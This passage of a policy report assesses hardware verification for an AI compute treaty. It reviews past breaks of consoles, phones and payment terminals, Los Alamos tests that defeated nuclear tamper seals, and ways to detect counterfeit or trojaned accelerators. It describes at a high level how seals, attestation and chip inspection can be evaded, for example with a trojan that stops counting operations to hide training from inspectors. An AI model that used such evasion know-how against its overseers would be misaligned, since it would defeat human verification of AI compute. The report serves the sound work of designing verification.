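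jpeisach (2025), in *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote*, lists protection against glitches and a "separation kernel", which keeps different kinds of code apart, among the features that Nvidia presented. These would address weaknesses seen in earlier consoles. But in July 2026 the Switch 2 was only 13 months old, about the age at which the original Switch's boot flaw became public.

### Phones and their separate security chips

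In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot code in iPhones from the 4S to the iPhone X. An attacker who connects to the phone by cable can run unauthorised software during startup. Apple cannot repair the flaw because the code is fixed in the chip. axi0mX found it after noticing that Apple had corrected a similar error in a later, updatable part of the boot software. Repairing one component of a treaty chip could likewise reveal a permanent flaw in another.

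Controlling the boot process did not give the attacker the phone's passcode. The iPhones in this group from the 5s onwards have a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that combines the passcode with a secret specific to the phone and limits the number of guesses. According to Apple's security guide, each guess takes about 80 milliseconds to calculate. Without the limit, trying all one million six-digit passcodes would take about 22 hours, so the separate processor provides most of the protection for a short passcode.

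Separate security chips have also had flaws. In 2020, the Chinese research team Pangu announced an unpatchable weakness in the Secure Enclaves of some of the iPhones that checkm8 affected. In 2022, the French security company Quarkslab took control of Titan M, the security chip in several Google Pixel phones, without opening the chip. Quarkslab exploited a programming error that wrote a single byte in the wrong place, and extracted keys that the chip was supposed to keep secret. Google fixed the error with an update.

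Forensic companies sell access to locked phones, mainly to police. They keep their methods secret, so the public learns what their tools can do mostly from leaks. Documents from the Israeli company Cellebrite, published by 404 Media in 2024, show that in April of that year its tools could not unlock iPhones running iOS 17.4, then the current version. Other documents from late 2024 show that Graykey, a competing product, could retrieve only part of the data from the iPhone 16. In a leaked briefing from October 2025, Cellebrite claimed it could extract data from Google's Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 phones even if they had not been unlocked since a restart, though it could not guess their passcodes.

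These snapshots go out of date as phone makers release updates and forensic companies find new flaws. Their most useful lesson for a treaty is that a phone with no published break may still have a working one that customers pay for and that the manufacturer and the public know little about.

### Certified PIN pads and a bent paperclip

Payment terminals have sensors and meshes like those in the enclosures described earlier, but cost much less. In *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two certified PIN pads that were common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece, one to take apart and one to attack.

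The Ingenico had switches that reacted when someone opened the case, a mesh across a whole layer of its circuit board, and another mesh around its processor. Both models protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well, but card details and PINs passed unencrypted between the card and the terminal. The team could reach that connection on the Ingenico with a bent paperclip through a compartment for optional accessories, and on the Dione with a needle through a small hole in the back. Neither attack set off the sensors, and attaching the tap took minutes with practice.

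Visa's certification rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing device cost that much, took more than ten hours, or was detectable. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these conditions. They also demonstrated the Ingenico attack on a working terminal in a London shop for the BBC.

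They blamed the design process more than any single component. An industry insider told them that the parts of a closely related product met or exceeded good practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how those parts fitted into the whole. The core specifications for the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing. An engineer laying out a mesh could easily miss that the wire beside it carried customers' PINs.

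Encrypting the PIN between card and terminal would not have fixed the problem for eight of the 15 cards the team examined. Those cards did not sign the list of PIN methods they supported, so an attacker could alter the list and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted. A treaty chip that supported an older, weaker reporting method could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

Criminals had already attacked terminals by then. In 2006, the year British shops made PINs standard, Shell withdrew card terminals from its British petrol stations after a fraud that involved tampering. At least one type of terminal therefore lasted only months under the new system. The exact survival time is unknown because criminals don't disclose when they first succeed.

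An attacker can also use a terminal to steal PINs without reading its keys. Drimer and Murdoch replaced a terminal's insides with their own electronics and made it play Tetris. Shostack + Friends' *Chip, Pin and Tetris* (2006) quotes their explanation that even perfect tamper resistance only stops an opened terminal from communicating with the bank. Someone could still present it to customers as genuine and collect their PINs. For a treaty, the equivalent would be an empty enclosure that looks right to a visiting inspector. The inspector would need a signed response from the enclosure in the room, and some way to rule out that it was relayed from a genuine enclosure elsewhere.

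### Newer terminals and the PCI scores

Later terminal research has mostly found software flaws and forgotten connections. In 2020, Aleksei Stennikov and Timur Yunusov reported that default passwords and programming errors made terminals from Verifone and Ingenico vulnerable. In 2025, Stefan Gloor described a test port on a Worldline terminal that gave full control of its Linux system without setting off the tamper sensors. A separate secure processor handled cards and PINs, so the port did not expose them. This separation worked much better than the design of the 2008 terminals, which left a wire exposed.

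Payment companies now approve terminals under PCI PTS, a card-industry standard. Version 6.1, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022), states that "virtually any physical barrier can be defeated with sufficient time and effort". It therefore sets minimum scores for the effort an attack must take.

| Attack | Minimum total | Minimum for carrying it out |
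|---|---|---|
| Break into the terminal to read keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Plant a device that records PIN entry on the keypad | 26 | 13 |
| Tamper with an ordinary chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Change the screen to trick customers into revealing a PIN | 18 | 9 |
| Reach magnetic-strip or contactless card data | 16 | 8 |

PCI's points total covers both finding an attack and carrying it out. The scale is PCI's own, so a 35 is not directly comparable with a 31 under ENISA's smart-card rules. A treaty could copy PCI's separate minimum for carrying out an attack, which prevents a product from passing only because an attack was hard to find, even though the attack is now trivial to repeat.

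Chip-card readers, the weak point in the 2008 study, still have a lower minimum score than PIN keys. That is reasonable if the terminal encrypts what passes through the reader. But the difference shows that a "certified terminal" has more than one level of physical protection, so a treaty would need to set a minimum score for each secret and each connection.

Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* (2025), a review for New Zealand's payments body, found that versions 3 to 6 of the standard left the physical requirements largely unchanged, and that most additions concerned firmware and the supply chain. Stable requirements are poor evidence for Grant Thornton's inference that modern terminals are better at resisting physical attack, because they could equally mean that other problems were more urgent.

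Version 7.0 appeared in May 2025, with 59 changes. Malone (2025) reports in *Just Published* that one change addresses keys that a terminal does not erase after tampering. It applies if extracting the keys destroys the processor that uses them and the terminal has forward secrecy, so a stolen key does not unlock earlier messages. This makes sense for card data, since the thief is left with a broken terminal and cannot read past payments. The same approach would be risky for attestation, because a key taken from a destroyed chip can still sign reports.

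### What the survival times leave out

None of the console breaks with a known method required a focused ion beam, and neither did the phone and terminal attacks described here. The console attackers used exposed wiring, glitches, programming errors and a mistake in the mathematics. Ion beams were important in the pay-TV and smartcard attacks, so their absence here is better evidence of what attackers needed than of what ion beams can do.

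If *C* is the cost of breaking a device, then

*C* = min(*C*ₗₒgᵢc, *C*wᵢᵣᵢₙg, *C*gₗᵢₜcₕ, *C*ᵢₙᵥₐₛᵢᵥₑ).

Huang's work put an upper limit on *C* for the original Xbox, but it didn't test the cost of an invasive attack because attacking the wiring was so much cheaper. If a designer encrypts the wiring and fixes the boot code, only the invasive route remains, and the record of mass-market devices provides little evidence of how much that would cost.

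Hobbyists also had much less money than a state, so an intelligence service could probably have broken many of these devices sooner. A laboratory could, for instance, have divided Gaasedelen's search for settings among a hundred consoles. Some breaks remain private. fail0verflow writes that it had been wary of releasing console exploits because pirates might use them, and forensic companies have a commercial reason to keep theirs secret. The published dates are therefore later than the first successful attacks.

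Other features of the record make protection look worse than it might be under a treaty. Console hackers can work openly, share discoveries with thousands of people and leave visible damage, while a host state has to work in secret and make its accelerators pass as untampered. Consoles and phones also have no enclosure that erases their keys when someone attaches equipment to the board. A good enclosure would have made the wiring attack on the Xbox and the glitches on the Xbox One considerably harder, though it would not have prevented the PlayStation 3's signature error.

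Sony, Microsoft and Apple can also fix most software flaws within weeks without asking anyone's permission, which helped their products last. A treaty might require both governments to examine and approve each update to a guarantee processor, to make sure neither was adding a back door. A known flaw would then stay unfixed during the review, and the host state's engineers would be among those reading the proposed fix.

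## Nuclear seals and inspection equipment under adversarial testing

Nuclear inspectors already rely on tamper evidence at sites that belong to the state they are checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so they seal containers, hatches and equipment, then return to look for signs that someone has opened them.

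Unlike locks, most seals break easily. They work because a broken seal is supposed to be hard to repair or replace unnoticed. Johnston (2006), who led the team that tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a tamper-proof seal would defeat the purpose, because it would keep no evidence of an attempt.

### How the IAEA uses a seal

The IAEA has used its traditional seal, a coin-sized copper and brass cap, since the 1960s. Wagman describes the procedure in *Small device, big effect*, an article in the IAEA's magazine. The inspector passes a wire around the item, threads it through the base of the seal and snaps the cap shut. Both halves have unique markings on their inner surfaces, which inspectors record beforehand. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire, and takes the seal to IAEA headquarters in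 Vienna, where staff verify it.

The inspector has to check the enclosure as well as the seal's identity and integrity. An intact seal on the door of a server rack would not rule out tampering if the back panel could be removed.

A newer version, the field-verifiable passive seal, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and needs no tools or batteries. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and sends them to Vienna. At the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with a special reader and compares the pictures on the spot. Wagman reports that the IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) describes how IAEA staff had to balance security against cost and ease of use. Sandia National Laboratories has since used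 the IAEA's published requirements as the basis for its own tamper-detection research, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Inspectors get a result sooner with the new seal, but the decisive examination now takes place in the host's building instead of Vienna. The result now depends on a reader that inspectors must carry and protect, although headquarters can still look at the photographs.

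Other seals use optical fibre. In one type, inspectors photograph the pattern at the cut end of a fibre bundle and later compare it with a new photograph. An electronic type sends pulses of light around a loop and records a break if the pulses do not return. Johnston lists both among the seals in nuclear use.

The IAEA already checks seals on a scale similar to what an AI treaty might need. It verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, compared with the 10,000 accelerators in this report's running example. The agency supplements its seals with surveillance cameras, which are themselves sealed, and with instruments that measure nuclear material directly. Inspectors can also compare what they find with the accounts the host state keeps. If someone emptied a container and resealed it perfectly, a measurement could still expose the theft.

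### The Los Alamos tests

Johnston's team spent about 15 years trying to defeat seals. A seal counted as defeated if the team could remove it and put back either the original or a counterfeit without detection by the normal inspection. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) covers 94 designs, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, plastic seals, bolts and three electronic seals, all of which the team defeated. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs in detail and defeated them all, using 393 different attacks.

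Each attack required only one well-practised person, using tools and supplies that almost anyone could obtain. The table gives the results from *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) for the fastest attack on each of the 244 seal designs.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
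| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. Once the attacker had practised, though, no design lasted more than about 30 minutes.

If a treaty put one seal of average difficulty on each of 10,000 accelerators, a practised attacker could defeat all of them in about 233 hours, or six working weeks, for about $6,300. The work on the chips themselves would take far longer, so the seals would add almost nothing to the time and money needed to cheat.

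More expensive seals did not take much longer to defeat. The correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation. Each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. Electronic seals were not substantially better than mechanical ones, because they had more parts to attack and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

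Half of the 244 designs protected critical applications, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. Johnston writes that even these could be defeated without a sophisticated attack. He does not name the 46 or report their results separately in either of his 2006 articles, so the averages cannot be applied to any particular IAEA seal. In the United States, "safeguards" also includes a country's protection of its own nuclear material against thieves, so some of the 46 may never have had to withstand a state. The field-verifiable seal came more than a decade after these tests.

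The evidence that inspectors would have missed the attacks also varies. Rigorous blind tests with the seal's actual users or inspectors confirmed only 7% of the 393 attacks, or about 28. Less formal tests confirmed another 7%. For 22%, users agreed that the attack would work after watching a demonstration, and for 30%, they agreed after a briefing. The team had no user to test the remaining 34% on, so it relied on its own experience. The claim that all 244 seals were defeated therefore rests partly on the team's expert opinion, though its members had years of experience in this work.

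The blind tests and demonstrations make the results hard to dismiss, and other experiments showed that people are poor at recognising tampering. At a conference on security seals, Johnston's team showed 72 tamper-detection experts some food and drug packages, and the experts did no better than chance at identifying the few that an undergraduate had quickly opened and closed again.

In another experiment, volunteers tried to identify forged impressions of clay seals. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they called far too many genuine impressions fake. If inspectors checked 10,000 seals, 100 of them forged, and misjudged a third of both the genuine and the forged ones, they would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag 3,300. Only one accusation in 50 would be right, and the host state could plausibly attribute them all to inspector error.

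These tests measured the easiest attack that worked, as the console record does. They don't show how much effort a state would need to defeat a well-designed seal that inspectors examined properly. The tests also left out the guards and cameras that might catch someone tampering with a seal.

### Better inspections and "anti-evidence"

Johnston thinks a modest seal used carefully can detect tampering better than a sophisticated one used badly. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and 27% had feasible but more difficult ones. Most of the simple countermeasures changed how people used the seal. Current practice has weaknesses, such as inspectors rarely having a genuine seal to compare with the one in front of them, and careless disposal of used seals, which gives counterfeiters parts. Johnston wants inspectors to practise on samples of attacked seals and to know the most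 likely attacks on the type they are checking.

Inspectors need training in a seal's weaknesses, but a treaty between rivals would probably give both sides the same information, and either side could use it to cheat.

Johnston also proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret that shows nobody has opened them and erase it when somebody does. A conventional seal detects an intrusion and must then preserve the evidence until an inspector arrives, perhaps years later. In the meantime, an attacker can erase that evidence or replace the seal with a counterfeit.

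One prototype, the Time Trap, picks a random key that only the inspecting side knows. When anyone opens the container, the device uses the key and the current time to calculate a code, displays the time and code, and erases the key within microseconds. An inspector who opens the container should see the present time and the correct code. Johnston illustrates the calculation with a key of 97,216 and a time of 10:30, written as 1,030. Dividing the key by the time and ignoring the remainder gives 94. Subtracting 26 until the result is no more than 26 gives 16, or the letter P. Because the key is erased, someone who opened the container earlier would not know which letter to display later.

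A single letter would be too easy to guess, so the prototype shows two, which gives 676 combinations. Two bytes of secret data would reduce the chance of a correct guess to 1 in 65,536.

The code also proves that the inspector looked at the seal, because an inspector who has not been told the code can report it only by reading it there. This matters because Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its inspectors. The code would expose an inspector who skipped the seal, but it would not stop a bribed one from ignoring other signs of tampering.

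A tamper-responsive enclosure that erases an accelerator's private key applies the same principle. The key is the anti-evidence, and a valid signature shows that it is still there. Johnston claims that an anti-evidence seal leaves an attacker nothing to hide, erase or counterfeit. That is true against a state only if the state cannot read the secret before the sensor reacts. The Time Trap contained less than $8 worth of parts, including a programmable microprocessor, and laboratories have read secrets from much better protected chips. The 244 tested seals were existing government and commercial designs, so the results don't show how well the team's own prototypes would resist the same tests.

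Johnston and colleagues suggest a similar approach for continuous monitoring. A sensor sends an "All OK" message of a few bits per minute, and only the inspecting side knows what the next message should be. If an intruder blocks the signal, the missing message alerts the inspectors. Petrie and Aarne propose this kind of signal for accelerators.

Cheap radio-frequency tags are a poor substitute for either kind of seal. A treaty might use them to keep a register of accelerators, but Johnston and colleagues found them easy to copy or to move from one object to another without detection. They warn that organisations often buy such tags for inventory and gradually come to rely on them for security. Physics Today's *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions* makes a similar criticism and describes counterfeiting and tamper detection as largely unsolved problems.

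### Equipment in the host's hands

Under the normal procedure, inspectors attach their own seals. Johnston and colleagues note that at sensitive sites, inspectors may only be allowed to watch the host's staff do it. A staff member could leave the seal slightly open, or palm it and attach a different one. Few seal designs account for this.

The host has legitimate reasons to restrict inspectors. Johnston and Maerli (2003) explain in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that the host is responsible for the safety of its site and has secrets to protect, so it may insist on understanding and approving any monitoring equipment. The IAEA tests new equipment at full scale to show that it meets agreed safety and security standards. If a device still causes an incident, the operator can ask the agency to remove it.

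The host and the inspectors therefore both have to trust shared equipment. The host needs to know that the device is safe and will not leak the host's secrets. Arms-control specialists call this assurance certification, which is unrelated to the product certificates described earlier. The inspectors need to know that the device still works as intended after the host has examined it, which is called authentication. These needs conflict because a private examination also gives the examiner a chance to alter the device, so each side has to worry about a back door if the other examines it last.

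Random selection can ease this conflict. Johnston and colleagues recommend "choose or keep" protocols, among other methods. Suppose the host supplies ten identical monitoring devices, and inspectors choose one at random to install and take the other nine away to examine. If the host has altered one device, there is a 90% chance that the inspectors take it away. Altering more than one makes discovery certain, provided the examination can find the change. This method becomes expensive for accelerators, but if inspectors took only one in ten and installed the rest, a single altered accelerator would have a 90% chance of going into service.

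Johnston and colleagues also recommend that inspectors keep the used parts, which the IAEA already does when it takes metal caps back to Vienna. Keeping them denies the host material for counterfeits and allows closer examination later.

Sometimes inspectors cannot handle every seal themselves. Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel would need staff to apply seals at one site and remove them at another about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, which describes work at Sandia, reports that the IAEA lets a facility's operators either apply seals or remove them, but not both, so inspectors still take part at one end of every journey.

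A data centre would have a similar workload. If 5% of 10,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would have to open about ten enclosures a week. Under the IAEA's rule, they could break the seals, but an inspector would have to close each enclosure. The inspector would also need to know what had happened while it was open, because a new seal would not reveal changes already made to the accelerator. Such changes are easier to detect in a spent-fuel cask, because inspectors can measure what is inside.

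Johnston and Maerli also question the IAEA's practice of storing measuring instruments and calibration standards under seal at the host's site between inspections, because current seals are not secure enough to justify it. The problem would be worse for a guarantee processor, because it would stay in the host's building for years and every report would depend on it. In *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue that adding standard encryption to seals does not solve the problem, because an attacker who reaches the instrument can attack it electronically or physically. They propose a cipher based partly on the one-time pad, which uses each piece of key only once.

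According to Johnston and Maerli, writing in 2003, the IAEA's metal cap seal was developed for domestic use in the United States and changed very little when the agency adopted it. A domestic seal protects a government's own site against thieves or disloyal staff, while the IAEA's adversary is the government itself. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can command a million to a billion times the resources of an individual or small group. The IAEA has since redesigned the seal, but the same mistake would be easy to make with AI accelerators. A commercial enclosure built to keep thieves away from a company's AI models would need a new assessment against state attackers before a treaty could rely on it.

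### Why accelerators are harder to safeguard

States have accepted nuclear safeguards for decades even though the seals are imperfect. Weak seals are tolerable because a cheater also has to get past several other checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend the same approach in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that every verification tool is imperfect and that treaties will often need to combine them. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules for computation in data centres verifiable.

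The IAEA's 2025 report shows how such a combination works. For each state, analysts identify the paths by which it could acquire material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. "Near term" paths take up to two years, "medium term" ones two to five, and "long term" ones five or more. The agency then sets detection targets for the steps along each path and checks the shorter and more sensitive paths more often. A state that defeated one seal would usually have several steps left and could be caught at any of them.

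Two features of AI computing weaken this defence. The first is that misuse can be much faster. A training run as long as the 54 days Meta recorded for Llama 3 could start and finish between annual inspections. By contrast, even the shortest category on the IAEA's scale extends to two years.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure the shortfall if uranium or plutonium leaves a container, whereas an accelerator with a copied key or an altered circuit stays in its rack with the right serial number and can keep producing valid reports. The forbidden computation may leave no trace if the host controls the logs and deletes the results. Power use and network traffic can provide independent evidence, but a declared data centre also uses a lot of power for permitted work. Verification would therefore depend more on the chip's physical protection than nuclear verification depends on a container's seal.

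Recovering from an interruption in monitoring would also be harder with accelerators than with nuclear material. The IAEA uses "continuity of knowledge" to mean its unbroken record of where material is and whether anyone has touched it. Inspectors lost that continuity at some sites in Iran after military attacks in June 2025. The agency told its members that it needed to address the loss with the utmost urgency, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Even a perfect seal would not have helped, because inspectors could not reach it. If they regain access to nuclear material, they can weigh and measure it again. Inspectors who returned to a data centre after a year would have to determine whether anyone had altered the chips, and they could not do that with a scale or radiation detector.

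The best reply to these objections is that a state may need to tamper with many accelerators, which is harder to hide than breaking one seal. If the state defeated 1,000 seals and inspectors had just a 1% chance of noticing each, they would almost certainly find at least one. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence as enough for verification.

That calculation assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of detecting tampering on each seal. The Los Alamos results suggest that an attacker could instead perfect a method that inspectors would miss on every seal of a given design. If there is a 20% chance that the host has such a method, the probability that inspectors discover tampering from the seals cannot exceed 80%, whether the host opens 1,000 enclosures or all 10,000. Using several unrelated seal designs and replacing them at unpredictable times would make a complete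 failure less likely.

The reply is stronger if it relies on the difficulty of altering the hardware behind the seal. One person could defeat thousands of average seals in a few weeks, but altering thousands of accelerators would take laboratories, staff and replacements for ruined chips, and other inspectors or intelligence services might notice these. That difficulty offers little protection against a host that needs to alter only five accelerators.

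## Detecting counterfeit and covertly modified accelerators

An intact enclosure is evidence that nobody has opened it since it was sealed, but not of what was put inside. A host state could declare 10,000 H100s, put weaker chips in some of the enclosures, and run the H100s they replaced in a building the inspectors don't know about. It could also alter the circuits of real H100s before enclosing them.

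Attestation does not solve this problem, because a valid signature proves possession of a key, not the identity of the silicon.

| What is in the enclosure | Would its attestation pass? | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| A relabelled older chip, or a clone of the declared one | Only with a genuine chip's key, or by relaying the challenge to a genuine chip | The whole die |
| A genuine accelerator with a replaced support component | Possibly | Another chip on the circuit board |
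| A genuine accelerator altered after manufacture | Yes, if the key still works | A few cuts or added wires |
| An accelerator altered in design or at the foundry | Yes | A few cells among billions, perhaps in every copy |

Inspectors can catch many relabelled chips by setting a heavy calculation with a deadline that an older chip would miss. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest checking a new device's claimed performance against that of known devices. They also worry that a designer might state false specifications. A speed test would not expose an accelerator that is faster than declared, because the chip could run slowly during the test.

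Jonathan Happel of TamperSec gave the example of replacing the CEC1736, a separate root-of-trust chip on the H100's circuit board that checks the flash memory holding the accelerator's firmware. A counterfeit CEC1736 could approve altered firmware while the accelerator's large die and its attestation key remained genuine. Happel did not demonstrate this attack, and any firmware check inside the H100 itself would make it harder. Inspectors could respond by installing a root-of-trust chip they had brought, if the host state would accept one.

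An accelerator edited with an ion beam should show physical signs, such as thinned silicon or freshly deposited metal, though inspectors would have to remove at least the heat sink to see them. A hardware trojan, a malicious change made in the design or at the foundry, leaves no such signs because the altered circuits are made in the same process as the rest of the chip.

### The red-team experiment

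The best public evidence on finding hardware trojans by inspection comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues. Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, so the team had both the chips and their design files.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the test. Moos could not alter the finished chips, so he made small changes to the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch. His colleagues, who did not know what he had changed or where, prepared the chips chemically and mechanically and took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers. Software then compared the images with the design files, checking each standard cell, a ready-made block of transistors that performs a simple logical operation.

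The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells, out of more than 1.5 million.

Moos had replaced one cell with another in 24 of the 40 changes. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) ran a new detection method on the same images and compared the results for these 24 changes.

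| Process | Replaced cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method missed half of the replaced cells on the smallest process. The newer method missed none, but bright flaws in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms. Image quality also depends on how cleanly the laboratory prepares the chip. Puschner points out that one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm.

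Someone has to check each flagged cell. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so it probably has at least a billion cells. At the 2023 study's overall rate of one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have more than 300,000 false alarms to check on every accelerator.

### Cells that look identical

Moos chose his replacement cells more or less at random. Dorschel and colleagues asked what an attacker could do by choosing them carefully.

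The method uses the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots when the chip is viewed from the back under the microscope. The researchers combined 50 images of each cell type into one clean pattern, then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that match, so 12 matches out of 16 gives 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three larger processes and 0.5 at 28 nm.

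Five pairs of cells at 28 nm and one each at 40 and 90 nm had a perfect similarity score of 1, and the closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes were logical opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. A sharper image of the same kind would not help tell apart two cells with identical via patterns.

To show the consequences, Dorschel and colleagues designed a trojan for Ibex, an open-source processor core. In the 28 nm version, swapping two cells made the processor treat all software as fully privileged, so any program could read protected keys or bypass firmware checks. They simulated the altered design but did not manufacture it. An ordinary functional test would expose this trojan as soon as a program attempted something forbidden. A trojan that activates only on a secret trigger would be harder to find that way,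 but would need many more altered cells.

Designers can prevent these swaps with little effect on the chip's size or speed. Leaving out the nine cell types in the identical 28 nm pairs increased the chip's area by 0.013% and slowed it by 0.047%. A foundry could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble any cells in the design. Designers have to exclude them before manufacture, so this would not help with H100s already in use. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as features shrink. That is a guess from four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nm, but it is relevant to the H100, whose process is much newer than any they tested.

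A foundry could also leave every visible shape alone and change the doping, the added atoms that determine how the silicon conducts. Georg Becker and colleagues described such trojans in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). Other researchers later made doping differences visible in an electron microscope, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that it would be costly and difficult to produce uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die. Finding 37 of 40 changes is therefore an optimistic guide to how well inspectors would do against a foundry working for a state.

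Designers can try to leave no room in a chip's layout for additions. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm process, while three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the most optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest shows that attackers can find room for a trojan, but it used design files, so it doesn't show that an inspector would miss one.

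### A trojan for AI hardware

A trojan in an AI chip can be very small if most of the attack is in the software. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) altered an image-recognition model so that up to three of its artificial neurons reacted unusually strongly to a hidden mark in a picture. One circuit added to the chip monitored a few bits of those neurons' output. When that circuit detected the signal, a second one changed the model's answer. On an unmodified chip the model still answered correctly, so software checks found nothing wrong.

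The added circuits increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%. Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable, but they did not try any hardware detection methods on it. An increase of 0.01% would be very hard to notice in power measurements, but the added circuits would be easier to find with a microscope, which can compare cells one at a time.

The study covers custom chips for small devices and excludes GPUs, but a host state could divide the work in the same way. Its training software could hide a signal in ordinary-looking data, and a small circuit in the accelerator could then stop counting operations. Inspectors who tested the chip without the signal would get a correct count.

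### Imaging a whole accelerator

At about 100 transistors per square micrometre, the H100's 80 billion transistors take up roughly 800 mm². The published imaging experiments covered far smaller areas.

Electron microscopes can resolve details of a few nanometres, but they image only the surface. To examine a whole chip, a laboratory has to remove one layer after another, which destroys the chip. By Ruhr University Bochum's figures, each image in the 2023 study covered about a hundred cells. At that rate, imaging just the lowest layers of a chip with a billion cells would take about 10 million images, which is four months of work at one image per second or 19 years at one per minute.

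An inspector could instead remove the heat sink and photograph the circuits from the back in infrared light, without damaging them. Andrew Huang, who broke the original Xbox's security, published a method for inspecting chips this way in 2023. The method is limited by its resolution. The optical attacks described earlier could distinguish details of about 1 µm, and a spot that size on an H100 contains more than 50 transistors. Infrared images could probably reveal the wrong die or a large added block, but not a swapped cell.

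X-rays can show fine detail beneath a chip's surface. In ptychography, an X-ray beam moves across the sample in small overlapping steps, a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step, and a computer combines the patterns into a three-dimensional image. EPFL's *X-ray world record* reports that a team at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024 using a synchrotron, a building-sized source of very intense X-rays. The team used an ion beam to cut the sample, which was less than 5 µm across, from a commercial chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours and that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one hour.

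Laboratories without a synchrotron get coarser images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an X-ray instrument built into an electron microscope at NIST. In just over ten hours, it imaged about 1,200 µm³ of a chip made on a 130 nm process, covering about 360 µm² of the chip's surface.

| Experiment | Resolution | Area imaged | Time | Time for 800 mm² at the same pace |
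|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron, 2024 | 4 nm | at most 20 µm² | 40 hours | about 190,000 years |
| The same, after the upgrade (in theory) | 4 nm | at most 20 µm² | 1 hour | about 4,700 years |
| NIST laboratory, 2026 | 75–80 nm | about 360 µm² | 10 hours | about 2,500 years |

Fonseca and colleagues think two hours would have been enough for an image of similar quality, which would cut the last figure to about 500 years. Their resolution was fine enough for the test chip's 160 nm wires but is much too coarse for an H100.

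These instruments are improving quickly. The NIST group's previous detector took about 240 hours to cover the same region. But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who include members of the team behind the 4 nm record, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are working on faster scans that take advantage of a chip's regular layers.

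X-ray imaging is non-destructive in principle, but the best results so far have come from chips that were no longer intact. The NIST group had thinned its sample to six circuit layers and 8.6 µm of silicon. *BeST* (2026) reports synchrotron measurements on one region of a 40 nm microcontroller that had also been thinned from the back. An accelerator prepared in either way would be hard to cool, so inspectors should not count on returning it to service.

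### How many accelerators to destroy

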